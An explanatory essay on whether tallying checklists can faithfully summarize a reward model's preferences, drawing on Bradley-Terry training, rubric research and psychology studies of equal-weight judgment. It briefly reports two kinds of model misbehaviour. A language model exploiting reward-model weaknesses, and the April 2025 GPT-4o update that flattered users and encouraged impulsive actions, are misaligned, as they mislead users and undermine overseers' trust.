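# Can tallying rules faithfully summarize what a learned reward model values?

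## Reward models, checklists and the tallying rule

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a single score to an answer to a prompt. It learns from judgments about which of two answers is better, and developers then use its scores to train a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A tallying rule counts the points in favour of each of two options and picks the option with more. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that such counts often predict real-world outcomes about as well as experts or fitted formulas. A separate, newer question is whether a count can also summarize a reward model, so that a person could read a short checklist and know what the network rewards.

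Here, a reward model "values" whatever raises the score it gives and "disvalues" whatever lowers it. The word implies nothing about inner experience.

### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models learn from preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the one a judge preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models. Someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, so the latest sources are worth checking. The judge preferred the second answer, but the label does not record whether this was because of the name, the caution or the length.

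Training turns many thousands of such labels into scores by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to one prompt. The model then sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network so that the formula assigns high probability to the labels the judges gave. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.05 when the answer the judges preferred leads by 3, and about 3.05 when that answer trails by 3.

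The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no probability, so a score of 4.2 means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device". A summary of a reward model therefore has to get the comparisons between answers right, but it can ignore the absolute level of the scores.

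Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text. They replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small "head" that outputs one number. The rest of the network turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers (4,096 for Mistral 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B, according to Liu and colleagues). In the simplest version, the head multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. The last step of a reward model can therefore be a weighted sum, but people can't read it because nobody chose or named the numbers being weighted.

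The score then steers training in a loop, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in plain terms. The language model receives a prompt and writes answers, the developer's reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The usual objective has two parts:

average score − τ × (distance from the starting model)

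The distance is a statistical measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and τ sets its weight. Reward models are imperfect, so without the second term, training can push the language model towards answers that exploit the reward model's weaknesses and are no better.

### Why anyone wants a summary

A developer about to run this loop would want to know what it will reinforce, but the score helps little with that. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparing scores shows which answer the reward model ranks higher, but not which features produced the difference. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a "black box" and proposes replacing the learned weights with written criteria.

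Reading the preference data also can't fully show what a reward model values, because some of what it rewards comes from the pretrained language model it was built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences between reward models to their base language models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on different base models while controlling for the source and quantity of preference data.

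Mistakes about what a reward signal favours can reach users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Tests before launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. It began rolling the update back on April 28, within days of the release.

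That episode involved a mix of signals, not one reward model, and OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. Still, a one-page list is appealing because a reviewer might have seen the entry "agrees with the user: raises the score".

### Three ways to add up a checklist

An item is one entry on a checklist, such as "cites a source". Psychologists call it a cue or a predictor. In a comparison of two answers, A and B, each item has a value x, which is +1 if the item favours A, −1 if it favours B, and 0 if it favours neither. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love, 2020) uses this coding for choices between a left and a right option.

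Some items, such as "contains a false statement", count against an answer, so each item needs a direction. Unit weights record only that direction, as +1 or −1. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues find the direction by counting how often an item points to the correct option (R) and to the wrong one (W). The item's validity is (R − W) / (R + W), and the sign of the validity is the direction. An item that is right in 70 cases out of 100 has a validity of 0.4 and one that is right in 55 has a validity of 0.1, but both get a weight of +1. When the aim is to summarize a reward model, the "correct" option is the answer the model scores higher.

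Suppose now that every item already points the right way, with n items on the list. The tallying rule computes

T = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

and picks A if T is positive, B if T is negative. A weighted sum lets the items count for different amounts:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Again a positive total means A and a negative one means B. A priority rule adds nothing up. It goes through the items in a fixed order and stops at the first one that separates the answers:

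choose A if xₖ = +1 and B if xₖ = −1, where k is the first item with xₖ ≠ 0

The best-known priority rule is take-the-best, which orders the items by validity. If the tally is zero, or no item in a priority rule distinguishes between the answers, the convention is to choose one at random.

On this coding, these rules differ in how unequal their weights are. A weighted sum with equal weights is a tally. A weighted sum whose weights double at each step up the list is a priority rule. With weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, for example, the lower four items total 15, so they can never outweigh the top one. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) report a single formula that covers the whole range in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*. Their automated system, which proposes and tests theories of how people choose, arrived at weights equal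 to each item's validity raised to some power. A power near 0 makes the weights nearly equal, as in a tally, a power of 1 gives the ordinary weighted sum, and a large power makes the top item dominate, as in take-the-best.

A weighted sum can also reflect the size of a difference, such as how many more sources one answer cites than the other, but a tally counts one extra citation the same as ten.

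### One pair, two verdicts

On many pairs, the choice of rule makes no difference. In the PRISM example, the winning answer names the right president and adds a sensible caution, while almost the only advantage of the other answer is that it is shorter. Most reasonable checklists would pick the winner under any of the rules. The rules give different results when the checklist items conflict.

In an invented example, a prompt asks which planet has the most known moons. Answer A is the single word "Saturn". Answer B says Jupiter, explains why at some length, cites a source and ends with a friendly offer of more help. The checklist has five items in order of priority, with made-up weights.

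| Item | Favours | x | Weight | Weight × x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right planet | A | +1 | 6 | +6 |
| Stays on the question | neither | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Cites a source | B | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Explains the answer | B | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Has a friendly tone | B | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | | −2 | | +2 |

The tally is −2, so the tallying rule picks B, which is polite but names the wrong planet. The weighted sum is +2, which favors A. The priority rule also picks A, because the first item separates the answers and the items below it don't count. If the top weight is lowered from 6 to 3, the weighted sum falls to −1 and favors B, while the priority rule still picks A.

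Whether the tally is faithful on this pair depends on which answer the reward model scores higher. If the model scores "Saturn" higher, the tally misreports its preference, even though all five items belong on the list and all five directions are correct. If the model scores the Jupiter answer higher, the tally matches the model's preference, but the developer has a reward model that prefers the wrong answer. Fidelity is how closely a summary reproduces the outputs of the model it summarizes, whether or not those outputs are correct.

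### What goes into a checklist

In the example, someone had to pick the five items, decide that B "explains the answer", and choose how to combine the verdicts. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) use separate symbols for the source of the criteria, the evaluator that judges each criterion, and the function that combines the results. ("Rubric" is the field's usual word for such a checklist.) Most of the work they survey uses checklists to grade answers or supply the training reward directly, rather than to describe an existing reward model, but the same choices arise in both uses.

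The most visible of them is which items to list. A longer list is not necessarily more informative. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CDRRM* that most examples in an existing dataset of machine-written checklists had at least seven items. When they deleted a few items at random and retrained their model on the rest, accuracy moved by at most 0.42 percentage points from a baseline of 95.65%. Much of the list was redundant. This mildly supports using short summaries, though deleting random items from an overlapping list is weak evidence about an item that nobody thought to include.

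Who decides whether an item applies gets less attention, but it can greatly affect the result. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares language models as graders, using the same checklist items written by physicians. On answers from a model that had not yet gone through the study's training, Doubao-lite marked 27.5% of the items as met that DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked as unmet, as a share of all items. A third grader gave the same model an overall score of 33.7, compared with 54.1 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although the two ranked eleven models in nearly the same order. Some systems use a panel of graders, and *Autorubric* (2026) offers majority, unanimous and any-vote options, which can produce different verdicts on the same item from the same panel. *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that a checklist is easier to inspect than a bare score, but that the meaning of each item still depends on the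 model that judges it.

The composition rule turns the verdicts on single items into one overall verdict. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) reports that existing checklist-based judges typically give every item the same weight. The main alternative to a formula is to have a language model read the whole list and return a score at its own discretion. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls this "implicit" aggregation, and calls a weighted sum of yes-or-no verdicts "explicit" aggregation. Implicit aggregation has a drawback for a summary meant to explain an opaque network, because the final score comes from a second opaque network.

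How much the composition rule matters is not settled. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) held the items and the verdicts fixed and changed only the weighting and grouping. No scheme helped consistently, and with one judge reweighting added 0.27 percentage points of accuracy. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, found a large effect from a different change. Their judge gave each item a graded score, positive for yes and negative for no, and further from zero the more confident the judge was. On one dataset, averaging those scores put 75% of groups of answers in entirely the right order. Reducing each score to yes or no and counting the yeses did so for 31%, and this method is known to produce many ties. The two results are compatible, because discarding the strength of each verdict is a different change from reweighting a set of verdicts.

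Fan and colleagues also show that items with equal weights can have unequal influence on the total. The judge scored answers that met an item about 22 points higher on average than answers that did not, but this gap varied widely between items, with a standard deviation of about 9. Items with wider gaps move the total more. Reducing the scores to yes or no still leaves some items with more influence than others, because the judge told met from unmet more reliably on some items. A judge that never erred would show a gap of exactly 1 on every item, but this judge's gap averaged about 0.71, with a standard deviation of about 0.37.

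### The question in three parts

One test of a tally is fidelity, or how closely it matches the reward model's scores. Another is reconstruction accuracy, the share of held-out preference labels (those not used to build the summary) that it predicts correctly. A checklist could do well on the labels and less well on the scores, because a reward model does not agree with every label.

If the match is imperfect, we also need to know where it fails. The residual is the part of the score that the summary does not account for. A small, random residual would be tolerable, but one concentrated in a particular kind of answer, such as confident and well-presented falsehoods, would not be, even if it were small on average.

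An overseer who relies on the summary to judge whether the reward model is fit for use may not find out that the summary no longer matches the model. Given only the five items above and their directions, the overseer could not tell which of the two planets the model would reward.

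## What studies of expert judgment found about equal weights

The claim that simple rules match experts can mean two things. A rule may predict real-world outcomes, such as a student's later grades, as well as the expert does. Or it may give the same answers as the expert, including the wrong ones. A faithful summary of a reward model must match in the second sense, but the most famous evidence for equal weights is about predicting outcomes.

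A formula that predicts an outcome well may not predict experts' judgments of it. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a study by Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula fitted to the features they had coded did predict survival. That success gave no grounds for using the formula to predict the doctors' ratings.

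### Equal weights against the experts

Dawes was writing 25 years after Paul Meehl's book on clinical and statistical prediction. Meehl had reviewed studies that compared formulas with trained clinicians and found that the formulas generally predicted better. Those formulas were what Dawes calls "proper" linear models, meaning weighted sums with the weights that best predict the outcome. An "improper" model gets its weights some other way, such as by guessing them, drawing them at random or making them all equal. Dawes wanted to know how much less accurate improper models are.

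Dawes's main evidence is a set of comparisons that he and Corrigan first published in 1974. Four of them involve real outcomes, and a fifth used ellipses whose values the experimenters set by formula.

In the psychiatric study, 861 patients took the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that gives 11 scores. From the scores alone, 29 clinical psychologists judged whether each patient was neurotic or psychotic. The outcome was a later diagnosis based on more information. Two more comparisons concern 90 first-year graduate students in psychology at the University of Illinois. Judges predicted each student's first-year grades from ten measures, including test scores, college grades and peer ratings. The judges were 80 other Illinois students in one comparison and 41 University of Oregon students in the other. In the last study, the members of the admissions committee judged 111 graduate students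 at Oregon from an entrance exam score, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college. The outcome was a later faculty rating on a five-point scale.

The figures below are correlations with the outcome, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Outcome | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
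| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Illinois grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Oregon faculty ratings | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

Equal weights beat the average judge in every row. Individually, only 5 of the 29 clinicians and none of the Illinois judges did better than the equal-weight formula.

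Perhaps more surprisingly, formulas with random weights also beat the judges on average. Dawes and Corrigan set the direction of each predictor beforehand, then drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 sets for each study. Most of the predictive power must therefore have come from choosing sensible predictors and getting their directions right. Dawes quotes his and Corrigan's conclusion that "the whole trick is to know what variables to look at" and then to know how to add.

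Equal weights have a more mixed record against fitted weights. They won in three rows, but two of those rows concern the same 90 students. Fitted weights clearly won in the psychiatric study, with a correlation of .46 against .34. Squaring these correlations shows that fitted weights accounted for 21% of the variation and equal weights for 12%. The psychiatric study was also by far the largest, with about 78 patients per predictor, while the Illinois data had nine students per predictor. Dawes reports that fitted weights may need 15 or 20 cases per predictor before they beat equal weights on new data. The faculty ratings are a borderline case, since fitting the weights on half the sample left about 18 students per predictor, and equal weights still won. The committee's .19 in that row is shaky because it rests on only 23 of the 111 students, as the committee had kept changing its rating scale.

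These equal-weight formulas aren't quite tallies. Dawes and Corrigan put all the predictors on a common scale before adding them up, so an excellent exam score counted for more than a good one.

None of the table's columns compares a formula's answers with a judge's. Even the second column, for models of the judges, gives the models' correlation with the outcome. If a judge's predictions correlate .33 with grades and an equal-weight formula's predictions correlate .60 with grades, the correlation between the two sets of predictions could be anywhere from about −.56 to .95. The table would look the same whether the judge and the formula agreed closely or tended to disagree.

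In Dawes's best-known practical example, the Denver police wanted a new handgun bullet in 1974, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman had the policymakers name what mattered (stopping power, serious injury and harm to bystanders) and had ballistics experts rate the bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three equally. They found a bullet with more stopping power than the one in use and less risk of injury, and all sides accepted it. Equal weighting was a compromise between people who valued different things, and nobody offered it as a description of what any of them valued. Dawes adds in a footnote that all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet, so any weighting would have picked one of those eight.

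### Replacing a judge with a formula

The models of the judges in the table come from a method called bootstrapping (unrelated to the statistical resampling technique of the same name). A researcher collects a judge's predictions on many cases, fits a weighted sum to those predictions instead of to the outcomes, and then uses the formula in place of the judge. The idea dates back to at least 1923, when Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, suggested using linear models to analyze "what is on the corn judge's mind".

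This sounds much closer to summarizing a reward model. Goldberg found in 1970 that the formula predicted the psychiatric diagnoses better than the clinician it came from in 26 of 29 cases. For the Illinois judges, every formula outperformed its judge.

The one published exception that Dawes knew of was a study by Libby in 1976. He gave 43 bank loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time on average and the formulas 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own formula. Libby thought the officers might be too skilled for bootstrapping to help. Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. He rescaled them, rebuilt the formulas from the same data, and found that 72% of the formulas now beat their officers. So the result depended on how the researchers scaled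 the ratios, a choice they made before setting any weights. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly.

Goldberg, Dawes and others explained the success of bootstrapping by consistency. A judge applies a policy erratically, and the formula keeps the policy without the errors. If this fully explained the success, the judges' weights should do better than random weights, because they would carry the judges' expertise. In the table, random weights do about as well as the models of the judges in the first two comparisons (.30 against .31 and .51 against .50) and better in the last two (.51 against .43 and .39 against .25). Dawes accepted that, at least in these studies, bootstrapping showed again that linear formulas beat people but gave no evidence that the formulas had captured anyone's particular expertise.

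Bootstrapping has a further problem as a way to summarize a judge, because a formula can beat the judge only on cases where the two disagree. When the judge is human, some of those disagreements are lapses that the judge would want to correct. A trained reward model does not get tired or distracted, and it gives the same answer the same score each time, so where a formula disagrees with it, the formula has missed something in the model.

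### Few examples and many

Later studies tested actual tallying rules on far more problems. *Learning From Small Samples* (Şimşek and Buckmann, 2015) used 63 real data sets from fields including medicine, sports, ecology and economics. The task was always to say which of two objects scored higher on some outcome. The tallying rule learned from training examples whether each item went with a higher or lower score.

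With very few training pairs, tallying generally did best because an item's direction is easy to learn. If an item points the right way in 70% of comparisons, Şimşek and Buckmann's formula gives a 70% chance of inferring its direction correctly from one informative pair, 78% from three pairs and 90% from nine. Weak items are harder to learn, and for one that is right 55% of the time the chance is only 62% after nine pairs, though mistakes about such an item also reduce accuracy less.

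When Şimşek and Buckmann trained on half of the objects in each data set, the order reversed. Logistic regression, which fits weights, averaged 74.7% correct on the other half. The priority rule take-the-best got 74.3%, and a rule that used only one item got 73.4%. Tallying came last with 72.5%, only 2.2 percentage points behind logistic regression.

Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010), in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*, also found tallying the most accurate method when the training set held only two objects. They examined why some runs were more accurate than others for two rules that use items one at a time. In the smallest training sets, getting the directions right correlated between .6 and .7 with accuracy, while getting the order of the items right never correlated above .2 at any sample size. They also cite earlier results on 20 data sets, where tallying got 69%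 of comparisons right. Regression got 68% when it too was limited to high or low values for each item, and 76% when given the full values. Most of regression's advantage in those data sets came from knowing how large the differences were, and fitted weights on their own added nothing.

Tallying therefore has its clearest advantage when outcomes are scarce, as they are when each one takes a student a year to produce. A reward model can score as many pairs of answers as the available compute allows, so someone summarizing it has little reason to give up fitted weights for fear of a small sample. They may still prefer a tally because it is easier to read.

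Two rules can also be about equally accurate and still differ on many individual cases. Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, compared five rules for choosing between two options based on three pieces of information. The rules included equal weights, a weighted sum and take-the-best. "Sensible" rules agreed more often than one might expect but still disagreed in 8 to 30% of the cases examined. If one of those rules were the judge and another the summary, the summary would be unfaithful in that share of cases.

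### How well a formula fits a judge

The evidence on whether formulas reproduce judges comes mostly from research on the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed in the 1950s. The items sit in the middle, like a lens, with the outcome on one side and the person's judgment on the other. Researchers fit one weighted sum of the items to the outcomes and a separate one to the judgments. The lens model equation then breaks the judge's accuracy into parts:

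rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these quantities, each a correlation, for 259 tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 individual judgments. The 2008 journal version includes 249 tasks.

| Symbol | What it correlates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| rₐ | the judgments and the outcomes | .55 |
| Rₑ | the outcomes and the weighted sum fitted to them | .79 |
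| Rₛ | the judgments and the weighted sum fitted to them | .80 |
| G | the two weighted sums | .81 |
| C | what each weighted sum leaves unexplained | .05 |

Putting the averages into the equation gives .53, close to the actual .55. The equation also shows why bootstrapping works on average. Replacing the judge with the judge's formula sets Rₛ to 1, which leaves G × Rₑ. That product averages .64, compared with .55 for the judges.

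The average Rₛ of .80, the relevant figure for fidelity, means that a weighted sum fitted to a judge accounts for roughly 64% of the variation in that judge's answers. This is good evidence that weighted sums can follow human judgments fairly closely. It is weaker evidence for tallies, because the researchers fitted the weights to each judge and generally measured the fit on the same judgments.

An equal-weight sum of the same items cannot correlate with the judge more highly than Rₛ. The fitted sum's errors are uncorrelated with every item on the list, so no other weighting of those items can predict them. The equal-weight sum's correlation with the judge is therefore Rₛ times its correlation with the fitted sum. If the two sums correlate .90 and Rₛ is .80, the equal-weight sum correlates .72 with the judge and accounts for about half of the variation in the judgments. The same limit applies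 when the judge is a reward model.

The remaining third or so of the variation is hard to interpret. Some of it is inconsistency, and some may be a real pattern that a weighted sum of the listed items can't express. C is a rough indication of how much is real, since it rises when the part of the judgments that the formula doesn't explain helps predict the outcome. C averaged .03 for novices and .17 for experts. It was also higher in tasks where the judges had to find or infer the items themselves (.13 against .03). Karelaia and Hogarth take this as a sign that the judges were relying on information the investigators had left out. So the formulas seem to have missed something useful, and to have missed more of it when the judge was an expert.

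The averages warrant caution. About four-fifths of the tasks were laboratory studies, many with only two or three items. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* also argues that earlier reviews failed to correct properly for measurement error and for splitting scales in two, either of which can distort correlations.

### Magistrates and bail

A more direct test of tallying comes from English courts. When a magistrate adjourns a criminal case, the defendant may go free until the next hearing, go free under conditions such as a curfew, or wait in custody. Dhami (2001), in *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, gave 81 magistrates 41 invented cases, each described by nine items such as the seriousness of the offence, the strength of the defendant's ties to the community and what the prosecution had asked for. She counted both conditional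 bail and custody as "punitive" and tried to predict each magistrate's decisions with three rules. She built the rules from 27 of the cases and tested them on seven others. The last seven were repeats, used to check whether each magistrate's decisions were consistent.

The tally gave a case one point for every item that pointed towards a punitive decision, judging by how that magistrate had treated the 27 cases. If the points reached the average for those cases, it predicted a punitive decision. The weighted sum worked the same way, except that an item counted for more if the magistrate had been punitive more often when that item was present. The third rule, which Dhami calls the matching heuristic, is a kind of priority rule. It checked the items in order and predicted a punitive decision as soon as one had a critical value. If none of the first few did, it predicted unconditional bail.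 For three-quarters of the magistrates, the best version of this rule looked at a single item.

Dhami works through the case of an 18-year-old defendant with no previous convictions and strong community ties, charged with a moderately serious offence. For one magistrate, four of the nine items pointed towards a punitive decision. This was below the magistrate's threshold of 5.89, so the tally predicted unconditional bail. The weighted sum was 2.84, below its threshold of 3.52, so it also predicted unconditional bail. The matching heuristic used only the offence and correctly predicted the magistrate's punitive decision.

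Across all the magistrates, these were the average percentages of decisions that each rule predicted correctly:

| Rule | 27 cases used to build it | 7 new cases | New cases, lenient decisions | New cases, punitive decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tally | 69.4 | 63.0 | 88.9 | 55.8 |
| Weighted sum | 73.6 | 59.3 | 65.3 | 60.5 |
| Matching heuristic | 74.0 | 65.6 | 50.5 | 71.6 |

Dhami concluded that the matching heuristic best captured how magistrates decide, and reports the same result for real hearings she observed in two courts. The tally was clearly the worst of the three rules on the cases used to build them, but on new cases it came second, and an overall test found no significant difference between the three.

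The last two columns matter more for anyone considering a tally as a summary. The tally and the matching heuristic differ by less than three points overall, but they err in opposite directions. The tally got nearly all of the lenient decisions right but little more than half of the punitive ones. It therefore made the magistrates look much more lenient than they were, which the 63% figure alone does not show.

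None of the rules closely matched the magistrates' decisions. Coin-flipping would get about half the decisions right. Each magistrate had only seven new cases, and for 57 of the 81, the best rule on the new cases was different from the best rule on the original ones. The magistrates were also inconsistent to varying degrees. On the repeated cases, 29 were perfectly consistent, but 12 had poor agreement between their decisions after Dhami allowed for chance. No fixed rule can predict both decisions when a magistrate decides the same case in two different ways. The weighted sum was also weaker than it could have been, because with only three cases per item, Dhami could not fit a proper regression and used a rougher set of weights.

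### The replies

In *Bailing and jailing the unknown way*, Bröder (2002) criticized how Dhami and Peter Ayton's article on bail decisions had compared the rules. He applied their procedure to simulated data and found that it led to invalid conclusions. According to *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions* (Leiser and Schatzberg, 2008), his objection was that the comparison was unfair because the matching heuristic had an extra free parameter. It could use whatever number of items best fitted each magistrate, while the weighted sum always had to use all nine.

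Leiser and Schatzberg ran a fairer comparison on 639 real cases from two traffic judges in a large Israeli town. They let the number of items vary for both kinds of rule, tried several ways of setting the order and the weights, and repeated the test on 50 random splits of the data. The advantage of the matching heuristic disappeared. The weighted sum did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The matching heuristic used fewer than two items on average, while the weighted sum used between six and nine when that number was not fixed.

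That near-tie is weak evidence that the rule describes how the judge decides. Leiser and Schatzberg had split the punishments at the median, so guessing would be right half the time, and the versions of the matching heuristic that they tested first averaged only 57 to 61%. Two very different rules can both look acceptable when neither predicts well. Their study settles the dispute about priority rules and weighted sums, but it did not test an equal-weight tally.

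They also found that one judge punished defendants who were both Arab and absent from court more heavily. This judge gave heavier punishments to 45% of Jewish defendants who came to court and 49% of those who stayed away. For Arab defendants, the figures were 46% and 89%. Neither being Arab nor being absent made much difference alone. A tally could give one point for ethnicity and one for absence, but it could not show that the judge reacted to the combination. The other judge showed no such pattern.

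### Tallying and people's choices in 2026

The most recent tests studied ordinary people, not experts. In experiments Jagadish and colleagues ran with their automated system, online participants chose between two options after seeing several expert ratings of each option and how reliable each expert was.

The researchers first tested the tally on choices from an earlier study, in which participants saw 24 pairs of options with four yes-or-no ratings. For each pair, they compared the share of people a rule predicted would choose an option with the share who did. The tally's average squared error was .078, or a typical miss of about 28 percentage points. An ordinary weighted sum had an error of .054, or about 23 points, and the more flexible formula the system had produced had an error of .038, or about 19 points. Take-the-best did about as well as the tally, at .076. The tally's figure is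 uncertain enough that its loss to the weighted sum could be partly chance.

The tally was less accurate when experts rated options on a scale. In ten experiments with ratings from zero to a maximum score, its error was .148. The best formula the system found had an error of .018, though the system had developed it on those same experiments. This formula gives more weight to reliable experts and to differences at the low end of the scale, so going from 0 to 1 counts for more than going from 4 to 5. If one expert favours the first option by 1 to 0 and another favours the second by 5 to 4, a tally counts this as a draw. In a preregistered follow-up, new participants chose the option with the advantage at the low end of the scale 58% of the time.

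The follow-up also included pairs that the researchers built so that the new formula and the tally would predict opposite choices. On these pairs, participants made the choice the formula predicted more often, by a margin of 36 percentage points (roughly 68% to 32%). The margin applies only to pairs where the two rules disagree, and on many everyday pairs they would predict the same choice.

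## Why weights often matter little, and when they matter a great deal

How often a tally and a weighted sum pick different answers depends on both the weights and how strongly the checklist items are correlated. If answers that cite sources also tend to explain themselves well, moving weight from one of these items to the other rarely changes which answer wins. Dawes describes the best weighting as a "flat maximum", a phrase he credits to von Winterfeldt and Edwards, because many other weightings predict almost as well. A short calculation shows when the maximum is not flat.

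### The correlation between two weighted sums

Let each item's value be the difference between answer A and answer B, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across pairs. Let a and b be two lists of weights for the same items, and R the table of correlations between the items. The covariance of the two weighted sums is a′Rb, which is shorthand for multiplying aᵢ by bⱼ by the correlation between items i and j, and adding up the results for every i and j. The variances are a′Ra and b′Rb, so the correlation between the two sums is

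r = a′Rb / √(a′Ra × b′Rb)

To convert r into the share of pairs on which both sums pick the same answer, assume that the two totals are jointly normal (bell-shaped) and centred on zero. The centring is harmless, because which answer gets the label A is arbitrary. Then

agreement = 1 − arccos(r) / π

Here arccos(r) is the angle between the two sums when they are drawn as directions. The sums disagree only on pairs of answers that fall in two wedges, each of that angle, out of the full 2π. Unrelated sums agree half the time, and identical sums always agree.

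Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of two items with weights of 1 and 3, and the summary weights them equally.

| Correlation between the items | r | Agreement on pairs | Pairs on which the items conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | .96 | 91% | 33% |
| 0 | .89 | 85% | 50% |
| −0.8 | .55 | 69% | 80% |

We can explain the drop by calling the items X and Y and rewriting the model's score, X + 3Y, as 2(X + Y) + (Y − X). The equal-weight summary captures only the first term. When X and Y rise and fall together, X + Y varies a lot and Y − X hardly varies, so the summary misses little. When one tends to rise as the other falls, X + Y barely changes from pair to pair, so the summary misses most of the variation.

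These figures are for an equal-weight sum that uses the size of each difference. A plain tally does worse because each item can only favour A or B, so two conflicting items produce a tie that has to be broken by guessing, while the reward model's choice always matches the item with more weight. With the same three correlations, the tally would agree with the model on about 88%, 75% and 55% of pairs. Real reward models are also not exact weighted sums of the items on any checklist. If the best weighted sum correlates .80 with the model's scores, agreement in the middle row falls from 85% to 75%.

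With longer lists, the sign of the correlations matters just as much. The five-item checklist from the Saturn example has weights of 6, 3, 2, 1 and 1. If we assume for simplicity that all its items are equally correlated with each other, an equal-weight sum agrees with the weighted one on 88% of pairs when that correlation is +0.3, 80% when it is 0, and 67% when it is −0.2.

Wilks proved in 1938 that when a composite has many positively correlated items, almost any set of positive weights gives nearly the same result. Einhorn and Hogarth showed in 1975 that for k items that all correlate at ρ, the squared correlation between an equal-weight sum and any other positively weighted sum is at least (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k. For two uncorrelated items, the correlation is therefore at least .71, even if one item's true weight is zero.

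### When one good thing costs another

McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, accepted these theorems but argued that they don't apply to most real choices. Nobody needs a formula to prefer a graduate applicant with high test scores and grades to one with low scores and grades. The choice is hard when one applicant has better scores and the other has better grades. Test scores and grades correlate positively among all applicants, but once the committee has removed everyone who is worse than another applicant on both, higher scores come with lower grades among those who remain.

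McClelland simulated sets of options after removing every plainly worse one. With two attributes, the correlation between them ranged from −.73 for a very weak trade-off to −1 for a severe one. With more attributes, the average correlation can't be as negative. Its lower limit is −1/(k − 1), or −.14 for eight attributes, and the simulated sets came close to that limit. Equal weights can still perform poorly in these sets, because their performance depends on how near the average correlation is to its limit. With eight attributes and an average correlation of −.11, the squared correlation between equally and unequally weighted scores can fall to .03 under Einhorn and Hogarth's formula.

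At a correlation of −.93, a moderate trade-off in these simulations, equal weights account for only about 12% of the variation in the judgments of someone whose true weights are .75 and .25. By the formula above, the two would agree on about 61% of pairs. At the same correlation, using the more important item alone is better than weighting both equally whenever that item's true share of the weight exceeds .58. When items conflict this strongly, a priority rule that stops at the first item can summarize a model more faithfully than a tally, even if the model adds the items up.

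McClelland uses the Denver bullets, which Dawes had used to argue for equal weights, as a counterexample. Stopping power and low risk of injury correlated −.98 across the options, and only three of the 80 bullets could rank first under any weighted sum of the two. Equal weights select a compromise bullet. Someone who put 70% of the weight on stopping power would have preferred a different bullet, and by that person's weights the compromise was worth only 65% as much.

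A low correlation does not always lead to a bad choice. In another of McClelland's examples, with a moderate trade-off and true weights of .75 and .25, equal weights choose an option worth 90% of the best one. A car buyer might accept that loss to avoid working out the weights. But someone summarizing a reward model needs the summary to pick the same winner as the model, so a different pick is an error however good that option is.

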